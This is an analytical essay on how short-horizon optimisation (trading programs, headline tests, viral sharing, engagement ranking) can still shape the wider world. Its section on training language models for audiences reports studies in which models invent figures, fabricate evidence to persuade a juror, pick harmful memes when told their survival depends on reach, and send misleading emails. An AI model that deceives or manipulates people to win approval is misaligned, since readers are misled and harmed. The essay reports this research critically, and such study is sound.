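The cryptocurrency crash began with real news, President Trump's threat of a new 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, and its feedback loop differed from the one in 2010. Many traders had borrowed to buy, and exchanges automatically sell a borrower's coins when their value falls too close to the size of the loan. Those sales lower the price, which forces more sales. Exchanges closed more than $19 billion of positions in a day. Their programs were dangerous because they responded to falling prices by selling more, so a program that takes prices into account, as the one in 2010 did not, can still be unsafe.

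### What regulators fear from AI trading programs

People at different firms had written different rules for the trading programs of 2010. The programs still acted alike, because most limited their holdings and many stopped trading when prices moved too far. Pausing was prudent for any one firm, but when many firms paused without coordinating, sellers had no one to trade with.

Regulators worry that machine learning will make this similarity stronger and harder to see. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, warned that firms using AI might take increasingly similar positions and react alike under stress, which would amplify shocks. One reason is that many firms may rely on the same few models or data sources. The committee also raised the possibility that a trading system might learn that periods of stress are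 profitable and act to make them more likely.

In February 2025 Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised the possibility that many AI agents, all told to maximise profit, would converge on the same strategies and perhaps on co-ordinated manipulation, which could feed bubbles and crashes. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the British regulators, criticised them for waiting to see what would happen and called for stress tests designed around AI.

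These are warnings about what could happen, and no official investigation has yet blamed a crash on programs that learned their own strategies. The most relevant evidence comes from simulations in which Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found that programs that learn to trade by trial and error can come to compete less with each other, without communicating, and earn higher profits as a result. In some of the simulations, this happened because the programs had all wrongly learned that aggressive trading is unprofitable. This is evidence that similar learning methods can produce similar behaviour, but not about how such programs would respond to a large sale in a thin market, which is the question raised by the 2010 crash.

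### What recovered and what did not

The quick recovery is a good argument for the view that short horizons confine a goal. By about 3:00 most shares were back to sensible prices, and by 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its level before the drop. More than 98 per cent of the shares that changed hands between 2:40 and 3:00 traded within 10 per cent of their 2:40 price. That evening the exchanges cancelled the trades at the most absurd prices. The main indices closed about 3 per cent down, on a day when the news from Europe was bad anyway. The crash's effects spread very widely but lasted less than an hour, and most people who owned shares and did nothing lost nothing because of it.

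Markets tend to correct this kind of error because anyone who buys a sound company's shares at half price can expect a profit. In this respect, a brief price fall differs from a worn lawn or a changed habit. But this incentive explains the recovery less well, because the programs' horizons were as short during the fall as during the recovery. The exchange paused trading for five seconds, and people then had time to check their data and decide that the prices were wrong. In Perrow's terms, the pause put a little slack into a tightly coupled system. Without it, the fall might have gone further, though nobody can say how much.

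The recovery was also incomplete. The exchanges cancelled only trades that were at least 60 per cent away from the 2:40 price. About 2 billion shares traded in those 20 minutes, up to 40 million of them more than 10 per cent away from their earlier price, and many of those trades stood. For example, an investor whose stop order sold 100 shares worth $60 each at a 36 per cent loss would have received $3,840 instead of $6,000, and the buyer would have gained when the price recovered a few minutes later. Cancelling trades created losses too, because a firm that had bought cheaply and already resold at a normal price could have its purchase cancelled but not its sale.

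Waddell & Reed wanted protection against falling prices, but it sold a large part of its order near the day's lowest prices. The firm gained nothing from pushing the market down, whereas Sarao's method worked only if his orders moved the price.

Confidence took longer to return than prices. In a June survey cited in a presentation by Kirilenko and colleagues, more than 80 per cent of US retail financial advisers blamed heavy reliance on computers and high-frequency trading for the day's volatility. The SEC introduced automatic trading pauses for individual shares within weeks, and at the end of May it proposed a single record of every order in the US share market. Its staff then spent about three months assembling the share-trading data for the investigation. Berman said that if such a record had existed before the crash, he could have given his speech a few months earlier.

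## Viral content and the worldwide audience behind an hours-long objective

In the flash crash, shares that fell too far attracted buyers, whose purchases pushed prices back up. Popularity online tends to reinforce itself instead, because each person who shares an item shows it to more people who might share it. A publisher or creator usually wants as many clicks or shares as possible for one item within a few hours, before attention moves elsewhere. The item's possible audience includes almost everyone with a phone, though most items reach very few of them.

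### Testing headlines

Many publishers choose headlines by experiment. An editor writes several headlines for one story, and the website shows each to a random group of visitors. The website then compares the headlines' click-through rates (clicks divided by the number of times the headline appeared) and shows everyone else the headline with the highest rate. Because the groups are random, any difference between the rates comes from the wording or from chance.

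Upworthy, an American website founded in 2012, was among the most successful users of this method and at its peak reached more readers than the *New York Times*. Its editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story and then pick the most promising to test. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) used the records of 22,743 of these tests, which covered about 105,000 headlines and 5.7 million clicks. After applying exclusion rules set in advance, they analysed 12,448 tests with 53,699 headlines.

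The average click-through rate was 1.39 per cent. In one test of four headlines for the same story, the best had a rate of 1.10 per cent and the worst 0.66 per cent, a difference of 4,400 clicks for every million views. The team counted positive and negative words using a standard dictionary and compared headlines for the same story. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each extra negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3 per cent and each extra positive word lowered it by 1.0 per cent. These effects are relative to the click-through rate, so at the average rate one extra negative word adds about three clicks per 10,000 views.

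An editor could not detect an effect that small in a single test. The average headline in the sample had about 3,800 views and 50 clicks, and a count of 50 can easily vary by seven in either direction by chance. If two headlines differed only by one negative word, the more negative one would win roughly 55 per cent of tests this size. A site that runs thousands of tests and keeps the winners will therefore drift towards negative wording, even if none of its editors prefers it.

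The tests also changed the conditions for later ones, so the result of a quick test depended on years of earlier headlines. Upworthy's later headlines had much lower click-through rates, which Robertson and colleagues take to mean that the style worked best while it was new. Other publishers had copied its methods by then, and Facebook had changed its policies in response, so fading novelty may not be the whole explanation.

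Visitors in a headline test don't know what other visitors clicked, so the test can measure how well the wording attracts individual readers. It provides much less information about how readers share the story with one another after publication.

### How sharing spreads an item

Researchers call the resulting set of shares a cascade. *Go viral or go broadcast?* (2020) describes the two extremes. In a pure broadcast, everyone gets the item directly from one source, while in a purely viral cascade each person passes it to one other person. Structural virality, a common measure of the difference, is the average number of links between two people in the cascade. For 101 people, it is just under 2 in a pure broadcast and 34 in a single chain.

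Suppose an item starts with S readers, and each reader brings in r more on average. The first round of sharing adds rS readers, the next adds r²S, and so on. If r is below 1, the total number of readers approaches S/(1 − r).

| First readers (S) | New readers per reader (r) | Total after five rounds | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1,111 | 1,111 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 1,969 | 2,000 |
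| 1,000 | 0.95 | 5,298 | 20,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.5 | 196,875 | 200,000 |

Raising r from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles the eventual audience, so when r is near 1, a slight difference in appeal has a large effect. An account with 100,000 first readers and a moderately shareable item still reaches ten times as many people as a small account with a very shareable one.

If each share leads to more than one new share on average, the total grows until the item runs out of new people to reach. The model in *Do Cascades Recur?* (2016) includes this limit. A highly shareable item reaches most of the people who might like it in its first successful burst, so later copies have few new people to reach. An item of moderate appeal can fade and then return in another community, perhaps long after its publisher stopped measuring it.

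### The same songs in eight separate worlds

It is hard to tell whether a hit was better than its rivals or luckier, because the public chooses only once. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts repeated the choice several times. They built a website where 14,341 participants, mostly recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 unknown songs, rate them and download any they liked.

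One group saw only the names of the songs and bands. The website randomly assigned the other participants to eight "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero. The researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity in the first group, whose members chose independently.

Popular songs were more popular, and unpopular songs less popular, in all eight worlds than in the independent group. The winners also differed from one world to another. To measure this, the researchers averaged the difference in a song's share of downloads across all pairs of worlds. The average was higher than the one they got by repeatedly splitting the independent group in two at random and comparing the halves. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

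The researchers ran the experiment in two forms. In the first, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, they appeared in a single column, and in the eight worlds the most downloaded songs came first. Inequality and unpredictability were greater in the second form. The column made other people's choices more prominent, but it also put popular songs where people look first, so position may account for some of the increase.

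Identical starting points can lead to different winners. In a simplified example, two equally good songs each start with one download, and each new listener picks one with a probability equal to its share of downloads so far. After many listeners the shares settle down, but the first song is as likely to end up with 10 per cent as with 50 or 90, because the first few choices influence all the later ones. If 1,000 listeners chose independently instead, each song's share would fall between 47 and 53 per cent about 19 times out of 20. Real listeners have their own tastes and copy one another less than in this example, which fits the finding that quality still had some effect.

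The eight worlds had the same songs and similar listeners. Showing people the download counts was enough to make each song's result depend on what strangers had done earlier, which is good evidence that coupling widens the upstream footprint without changing the horizon. Showing the counts also made the results harder to forecast. Salganik and colleagues suggest that experts fail to pick hits because there is a limit to what anyone can know in advance, however skilled. Afterwards, success looks more predictable than it was, because everyone in a given world seems to agree about which songs are good.

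The researchers think social influence is stronger outside the experiment, where marketing, critics and the media play a part. Their participants chose among only 48 songs, could take part only once and couldn't discuss the music. A later version with 2,930 participants, whose backgrounds and preferences were quite different, gave similar results.

### Most items reach few people

The website offered every song to every participant, but most posts never get that much exposure. *Finding polarised communities and tracking information diffusion on Twitter* (2023) examined tweets about the Irish abortion referendum. In at least half of the cascades, nobody retweeted a retweet, and many cascades consisted of a single retweet. Similarly, a tiny fraction of petitions collect the vast majority of signatures, according to studies cited in *The Message or the Messenger?* (2017).

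Sharad Goel and colleagues compared a simple model of sharing with about a billion events on Twitter. *T-RECS* (2021) repeated their simulation and reports that in one setting about one item in a thousand became popular, meaning it reached at least 100 people. At that rate, someone who posted once a day would wait almost three years on average for a popular item.

Successful items often owe their reach to a few large accounts. *A Survey of Information Cascade Analysis* (2020) examined cascades on Weibo, a Chinese social network. Among those with fewer than 3,000 shares, median structural virality rose slightly with size, from 1.97 to 2.26. Above 3,000 shares it fell to 2.05, close to the value for a pure broadcast. The survey attributes the drop to promotion by organisations and celebrities with many followers.

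In practice, a typical post depends mainly on its author's followers, and a typical successful post also depends on a few famous people. These people may live in many countries, but they are a tiny part of the world's population.

Even with better data, it remains uncertain which items will succeed. In 2016 Travis Martin and colleagues tried to predict how far tweets would spread, using extensive data on each tweet's content, its author and the author's past success. Their best models explained less than half of the variation in cascade size.

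### Training language models to win an audience

An editor can test 25 headlines, but a language model can write thousands of posts and learn from readers' reactions. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied what such a model learns by training two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts.

For the posts, a model read a news article and wrote two versions, with instructions to get the most likes while staying faithful to the facts. GPT-4o-mini, a model from OpenAI, then simulated 20 readers, who each chose a post to like and gave their reasons. The researchers trained the first model on the version that most readers preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the readers' reasons. Each training run took one or two hours on a single graphics processor.

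El and Zou then compared each trained model with its untrained version on 1,024 new articles. These are the results for text feedback:

| Model | Contests won against the untrained version | Posts containing disinformation, before and after | Posts encouraging harm, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% | 1.60% → 1.86% |
| Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% | 0.98% → 1.37% |

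The paper's summary gives the increase in disinformation for Qwen as 188.6 per cent, which is about 32 more posts out of 1,024. Disinformation fell for Llama. The test was also narrow. It checked only whether a post contained numbers that were not in the article, so an entirely false story with no numbers would have passed. In one example, an article about a bombing in Pakistan reported at least 78 deaths, and the trained model wrote 80.

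The results also depended on who the readers were. The 20 readers were characters with short biographies, among them Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. When El and Zou replaced them with readers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, disinformation in posts rose in only one of four combinations of model and training method. The increases in populist language in election statements and in misleading claims in sales pitches held up better on average.

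Real people also took part in one test, of sales pitches rather than posts, and preferred the trained model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56 per cent). The statistical test treated these comparisons as independent, but they came from 38 people who each answered about 25 questions, so the result is less certain than the published figure suggests.

Each training signal in the experiment came from one choice between two posts, so training did not reward planning ahead, yet Qwen still learned to invent figures. Training on one step at a time, as MONA does, would not prevent this, because the invention happens within a single step.

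Like the independent listeners in the music experiment, the simulated readers did not see one another's choices, so the study doesn't show what a model would learn from an audience whose members influence each other. Other teams have started to study this. *From Latent Influence to Language* (2026) describes earlier models trained on simulated spread through a network or on counts of likes and retweets.

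Later experiments support the basic mechanism in other settings. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had models play the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey and rewarded them mainly for how far they moved a simulated juror towards conviction over three exchanges. With a sceptical juror, the models went from inventing about one claim per trial to inventing more than six.

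Teaching the models to recognise invented claims made them almost perfect at spotting them but hardly reduced their use of dishonest or coercive tactics. Directly penalising the tactics cut their use by more than half, but left the models less persuasive than they might have been. Each exchange had only one speaker and one listener, so inventing evidence doesn't require a large audience.

Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *MemeEconomy*, had ten models choose memes to post in a simulated online community. When the researchers told the models they had to reach a target to stay in the game, all ten chose harmful memes more often, by an average of 15 percentage points. The simulation usually rewarded harmful memes most, so it is not evidence that such memes do best in real life. But the researchers had not told the models how memes were rewarded, and the models chose this way from the first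 round, so they seem to have predicted that harmful content would do well.

Deception can also spread between models. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) found that 12.6 per cent of 2,583 emails between competing AI sales agents were misleading or otherwise improper, though nobody had tried to provoke this. An agent was more likely to send such an email after receiving one.

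*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), the main evidence on the other side, describes a chat model for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger that its developers optimised for engagement over 15 months while monitoring safety. Engagement rose and violations of instructions fell by 78 per cent. The figures come from the developers, and a model can follow instructions without being truthful, but the results suggest that the outcome depends on what else developers measure. One version scored much better with the automated judge that stood in for users, but real users engaged with it less. Simulated readers could mislead a publisher in the same way.

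### Horizon, links and audience size

A deadline of a few hours excludes some of the world because an item, unlike a signal in a cable, needs people who are awake to pass it on. If someone in London posts an item at 9 a.m. and counts only the next three hours, most people in California will be asleep throughout.

The effect of the deadline also depends on how readily people share. In the table of sharing rounds, an item with r at 0.5 has reached 98 per cent of its eventual readers after five rounds, so a longer deadline would add almost nothing. An item with r at 0.95 has reached only about a quarter of them. A short horizon therefore cuts the reach of the rare items that spread well but makes little difference to ordinary ones, because weak sharing already limits their reach. It also doesn't stop an item from spreading after the deadline, and readers can still remember a false claim after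 its author stops counting clicks.

The links between readers determine how much a result depends on strangers. The music experiment is the best evidence for this, because the researchers changed what listeners could see of one another's choices but kept the songs the same. These links allow both small and huge footprints in the same system, since an item that the first few readers ignore goes no further. The typical post's small reach is therefore weak evidence against the view that links matter, because it shows only what happens when people could pass something on but don't.

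Audience size matters most for small, repeated effects. One more negative word in each headline in Robertson and colleagues' sample would have added about 65,000 clicks over 205 million views, too few for any single editor to notice. Language models could easily increase this scale, because thousands of accounts could use copies of one model that had learned to exaggerate. Nobody has measured this on a real social network, and El and Zou's mixed results make it hard to say how large the effect would be.

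## Engagement-driven recommendation and the effects of repetition

When someone opens a social media app, the platform may have hundreds of posts to choose from and room on the screen for one or two. It ranks them in a fraction of a second. Within a few more seconds the user taps something or scrolls past, and the platform's objective does not include any later effects of that ranking. The platform makes a new choice for every user every few seconds and trains its software on the results.

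### How a ranking score works

For each post a user might see, a model estimates the chance that the user will like it, share it, comment on it and so on. The platform multiplies each estimated chance p by a weight w, which its staff choose, and adds up the products:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

The post with the highest score goes to the top. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement, including reposts, replies and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. The weights that Twitter published with its code were 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 13.5 for a reply and −369 for a report of abuse, so one expected reply counted as much as 27 expected likes.

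Suppose a like is worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a plain share 5, and a substantial comment 30. A user opens the app, and the platform has three posts to rank.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reaction or share | Chance of a long comment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 20% | 4% | 1% | 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.70 |
| A local paper's report on the school budget | 8% | 3% | 0.5% | 0.08 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.38 |
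| An attack on the other party over schools | 5% | 6% | 3% | 0.05 + 0.30 + 0.90 = 1.25 |

The attack ranks first, but it would rank last if only likes counted, because it is the post this user is least likely to like. With the other two weights unchanged, the attack ranks above the photo whenever a comment is worth more than 2.5 points, so the order depends on a weight that someone at the company chose.

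The attack gets the same 0.90 points for comments whether the user is likely to write "well said" or "this is a lie". The score has no term for whether the post is true, whether the user will be glad to have read it, or whether the argument in the comments will end a friendship. It also has no term for what the author will write tomorrow after seeing that the attack did better than last week's calmer post. A platform can add terms, as Twitter did with its penalty for reports, but anything it leaves out has a weight of zero.

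### How small decisions add up

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recorded what users of X (formerly Twitter) saw over ten days. Participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, though heavy users raised the average and half saw 94 or fewer. If a change in the ranking weights made one post in a hundred an attack instead of a news report, a typical user would see one or two more attacks a day and might not notice. At an average of 158 posts each, a billion daily users would together see about 1.6 billion more attacks a day.

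Each user gets a different feed, but the ranking weights are usually the same for large groups of users, and the model learns from all of them. When staff double the weight on comments for such a group, all their feeds shift towards posts that provoke comments, so the shifts add up instead of cancelling out.

Retraining can also create a loop that preserves mistakes, because the next model learns little about posts that the current one never showed. Suppose a user would comment on 2 per cent of football posts and 2 per cent of gardening posts, but the model starts with estimates of 3 and 1 per cent, so it shows only football. Its football estimate eventually falls to the correct 2 per cent, but this is still higher than its 1 per cent estimate for gardening. The user never sees a gardening post, so the model never corrects its gardening estimate. Platforms show some posts they are unsure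 about partly to avoid this problem.

Piccardi and colleagues describe a common hypothesis about a political version of the loop, in which users engage more with posts that match their views, the system responds by showing more of them, and the feed grows more one-sided. Carroll and colleagues showed that a system that maximizes total engagement over many visits may also gain by changing what users like, but the loop can occur even when the system makes only one-step predictions.

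### Facebook's 2018 change of weights

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, announced that the News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", such as conversations among friends and family, over passive reading and watching. He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result, but he thought the time they did spend there would be more valuable.

Much of what outsiders know about the consequences comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, copied before she left the company in 2021. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that September that Facebook's internal point system gave 1 point for a like, 5 for a reaction or a plain share and 30 for a substantial comment, the weights used in the example above. Multipliers then raised or lowered the points according to how closely the people involved were connected. According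 to the documents, another, less public reason for the change was that users had been commenting and posting less.

Company data scientists later warned of "unhealthy side effects" on political and news content. Publishers and political parties had noticed that posts that started arguments reached more people, and they were changing what they wrote. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 per cent negative, and attributed this to the new ranking.

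*The Washington Post* used the same documents to trace how Facebook weighted the angry-face reaction. From 2017, Facebook counted every emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. In 2019 its data scientists confirmed that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. The company cut the weight of the angry face to zero in September 2020. Its researchers found that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were as active on Facebook as before.

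The Polish estimate is weak evidence of causation. It came from campaigners with a reason to blame someone else for the tone of their campaign, and no similar party elsewhere was still subject to the old ranking for comparison. Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before it existed. The angry-face finding is stronger evidence because the company changed one weight and then looked at what users saw.

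After the 2018 change, each ranking choice still depended on what a user was likely to do with a post soon after seeing it, so the ranking's horizon was not obviously longer or shorter. If the Polish team was right, changing a few numbers in a formula in California was enough to alter, without anyone at Facebook asking for it, how a party in Warsaw spoke to voters.

### What people click and what they say they want

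Milli and colleagues tested whether ranking by engagement gives people what they would choose. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and they also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

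Compared with the most recent tweets, the ranked tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations, or SD), were more partisan (0.24 SD) and were more hostile towards the reader's political opponents (0.24 SD). Reading them left people feeling worse about those opponents (0.17 SD). A standard deviation measures how much ratings ordinarily vary, and a shift of 0.1 SD would move someone from the middle of a group to about the 54th percentile.

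Participants wanted to see the ranked tweets slightly more than the recent ones overall (0.06 SD), but they wanted to see the ranked political tweets less (0.18 SD). Twitter had found in its own tests that the ranking made people spend more time on the site. People were apparently spending time on political tweets that they would rather not have seen.

The researchers then sorted each person's twenty or so tweets by whether the person wanted more like them, and kept the top ten. This list was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost all the improvement came from dropping tweets by the other side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side, which readers enjoyed, were about as common as in Twitter's list. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, the hostility fell greatly, and people did not see more from their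 own side.

Both lists scored tweets one at a time, and people gave their preferences shortly after reading each tweet, so the objective's horizon was no longer than before. The list improved because the objective measured something different. The test was small, with only twenty tweets per person, about half of them chosen by Twitter's ranking. Preferences given so soon after reading may also not last.

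### Switching the ranking off

The largest test of lasting effects took place during the 2020 US election, when university researchers and Meta replaced the ranked Facebook and Instagram feeds of some consenting users with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part between October and December, according to Princeton SPIA (2023), the public affairs school where Andrew Guess, one of the lead researchers, worked. Meta could not restrict or censor the findings.

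People with chronological feeds spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends and sources with politically mixed audiences. Their political attitudes hardly changed. The effect on affective polarisation, hostility towards supporters of the other party, was smaller than 0.03 SD and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Two companion trials, one of which removed reshared posts, had similar results.

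In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues objected to the study in a letter to *Science*, which had published it. Facebook had introduced temporary emergency measures around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. These measures changed the ranked feed that the trial used for comparison and reduced the misinformation in it. Readers might therefore wrongly conclude that Facebook's ordinary ranking protects people from misinformation better than a chronological feed does.

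The objection applies most directly to the findings on what people saw, and its effect on the attitude result is less clear. If the emergency measures made the ranked feed calmer than usual, the trial compared a chronological feed with an unusually mild version of ranking and would have understated any harm that ranking normally does. The researchers could not have kept the ranking fixed, because the platform can change it at any time.

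### Switching the ranking on

Switching a ranking off may reveal little if its effects have already happened. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested switching it on as well as off. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users of X to keep to a randomly assigned feed, either ranked or chronological, for seven weeks. About three-quarters had been using the ranked feed, which was the default, and the rest the chronological one. The assignment therefore switched ranking on for some people and off for others, while the rest kept their existing feed.

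The table gives the effect of each switch, in SD, compared with people who did not have to switch.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
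| Partisanship and hostility towards the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Following conservative activists | +0.18 | −0.01 |

All the effects of switching X's ranking on are statistically significant except the one on partisanship and hostility, and none of the effects of switching it off are. The ranking promoted conservative posts and posts by political activists, and it showed posts from news organisations 58 per cent less often than the chronological feed did.

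Users who saw activists in the ranked feed began to follow them, and followed accounts also appear in the chronological feed. After seven weeks with the ranking on, users' chronological feeds contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. People who turned the ranking off kept the accounts they had already followed, which can continue to fill part of their feeds for years.

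This could explain why the 2020 trial found nothing, although the evidence comes from one platform under one owner. The evidence on switching the ranking on also comes from a fairly small sample of 1,206 people, including those whose ranking stayed off, all of whom had chosen the chronological feed before the study. Gauthier and colleagues found that age, education and similar traits did not explain why switching the ranking on had a different effect from switching it off, but they could not rule out differences in personality. The political effects were concentrated among Republicans and independents.

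### Changing what the ranking favours

Other researchers have left the ranking on and changed what it favours. Piccardi and colleagues did this on X in the summer of 2024, during the American presidential campaign, without the company's help. Their browser extension intercepted each participant's feed and used a language model to check every political post for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic attitude, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to working with the other party. A post with at least four of the eight counted as hostile.

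The researchers ran two experiments at the same time, one with 727 participants and one with 529. After three days without changes, they altered the treated participants' feeds for a week, pushing hostile posts far down in the first experiment and adding hostile posts in the second. Each experiment had its own untreated participants for comparison. People rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) before and after.

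Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than the comparison group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compare this with about three years of the long-run rise in American partisan hostility. The intervals around both estimates come close to zero, and the one for warming runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. For the version published in *Science* in 2025, Northeastern University, where one of the researchers works, reports a change of about two points in each direction.

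One group saw 91 per cent fewer hostile posts than its comparison group and the other saw 23 per cent more, yet their feelings moved by nearly the same amount. This may be chance, since the estimates are rough, or people may react more to an increase in hostility than to a decrease.

Anger and sadness also changed by about four to five points on a 100-point scale while people were scrolling, but a survey after the experiment showed no lasting difference. Participants did not use X significantly more or less, and three-quarters said they had not noticed any effect of the extension.

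Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' own rankings or to one of five alternatives. Two of the alternatives reordered posts to favour qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also pushed down insults and outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. A fourth showed posts that contradicted stereotypes about the parties, and the fifth added news from reliable sources.

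Taken together, the five alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 SD. The gap between how warmly people rated their own party and the other party narrowed by 1.5 degrees, partly because they rated their own party less warmly. Only two alternatives had a statistically significant effect individually, the one that pushed down outrage and the one that added news.

Engagement changed little. Active time fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but rose by about 19 on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that platforms can sometimes make social improvements without losing business. That seems fair for small changes, although the extension measured active time only on computers, and a platform may care more about advertising views or whether users return years later.

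People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (0.038 SD), mainly because of the alternatives that added news or challenged stereotypes. People may enjoy a ranking less even if it makes them less hostile.

### What the sceptics get right

Sceptics can point out that, across these studies, rankings consistently change what people see and how long they stay, but mostly not their political attitudes. In the 2020 trial, removing the ranked feed altogether did not measurably change people's hostility. Gauthier and colleagues found effects on opinions about current events, but none on hostility in either direction. Stray and colleagues reduced hostility a little, but six months of treatment had no significant effect on empathy, news knowledge, well-being or support for partisan violence.

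Partisan hostility also has other sources. Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found in 2017 that polarisation in America had grown fastest among the groups least likely to use the internet and social media. These trials also weaken the case that engagement ranking is the main cause of the country's divisions.

The trials are also evidence against a simple version of the argument about repetition. If each hostile post had a small effect that faded slowly, months of exposure should have far larger effects than a week. Piccardi and colleagues moved feelings by about two degrees in a week, and Stray and colleagues narrowed the gap between the parties by 1.5 degrees in six months. The interventions and measures differ, and the longer study could not change what people saw on their phones, where most social media use happens. Still, the comparison suggests that the effect on feelings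 levels off quickly. Lists of followed accounts are a better example of accumulation, because they stay the same until somebody changes them.

The null results differ less from the small positive ones than they seem to. The 2020 trial's margin of error on polarisation was about 0.03 SD either way, so it could easily have missed an effect the size of the one Stray and colleagues found. On this evidence, the effect of rearranging one person's feed on their hostility is probably close to zero but may not be zero.

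Whether that matters depends on scale. If hostility follows a bell curve and everyone in a population of 100 million becomes 0.027 SD less hostile, about 1.1 million people move from above the original average to below it. Nobody could identify these people, and most would have been near the average already. A shift of that many votes could decide a close election, but the trials measured feelings about parties, which do not translate directly into votes.

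### What changing one feed at a time cannot show

In all of these trials, researchers changed the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else's stayed the same. This is a good way to find out how a feed affects its reader, but it misses any effect that passes through other people.

Suppose a typical user sees 16 hostile posts a day, and a new ranking hides half of them. In a small trial, treated users see 8 and the others still see 16. The people who write the posts keep almost all their readers, so they carry on writing them. The measured effect is 8 fewer hostile posts a day for each treated user.

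If the platform gave the new ranking to everyone, the people who write such posts would lose half of their audience for them. If they responded by writing a quarter fewer, users would see 6 a day, and the true reduction would be 10. If they instead learned to word their attacks so that the ranking caught only half as many, users would see 12 a day, and the true reduction would be 4. The trial's estimate would be wrong in both cases, and researchers could not tell from its data whether it was too high or too low.

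Even during a trial, measuring the difference between treated users and a comparison group misses part of the effect. If treated users become less hostile and post fewer attacks, their friends in the comparison group benefit too, and any benefit that both groups share cancels out. This spillover is tiny when a trial has a few thousand participants among hundreds of millions of users, but for the same reason the trial provides almost no evidence about what would happen if everyone's feed changed.

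Ranking also affects the chronological feeds. Someone who switches to one still reads posts by people competing for places in everyone else's ranked feed. They may also follow many accounts that the ranking once recommended, as Milli and colleagues acknowledge. So the trials compared ranking with a chronological view of a network that years of ranking had shaped, and nobody has been able to observe the same network without ranking.

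Stray and colleagues expect their rankings to reduce polarisation more if a platform adopted them for everyone, because users who became less hostile would share fewer hostile posts, and politicians and journalists would have less reason to write them. The Polish party's team said that the ranking had changed what it wrote, which fits this. Stray and colleagues say that their design cannot estimate these wider effects, so the expectation remains untested.

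To measure effects on whole communities, researchers would have to change the feeds of entire communities and compare them with others. Salganik and colleagues could do this in their music experiment because their eight worlds were separate and started out the same. On a real platform, friendships cross the borders of towns and countries, and countries are too few and too different from each other for a reliable comparison. Facebook's 2018 change reached the whole network, including the people who write for it, but there was no comparable network that kept the old weights.

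## Whether a wide footprint means that a system steers the world

If the Polish party's staff were right, Facebook's ranking changed how they wrote, although the party's next campaign did not count toward the ranking's objective. Someone who thinks footprints matter only when a system's objective rewards shaping them would treat this as a side effect that people can measure and limit, like factory smoke. A system whose objective rewards changing people is more worrying, because it is also rewarded for getting around the limits.

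To use this distinction, people need to be able to tell the two kinds of system apart, preferably before either does any harm.

### Responding to something and controlling it

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use diagrams of causes and effects, called causal influence diagrams, to work out what an objective gives a system reason to do. Squares stand for decisions, diamonds for what the system maximises, and circles for everything else. Arrows run from causes to effects, and an arrow into a square means that the system can see the arrow's source when it decides.

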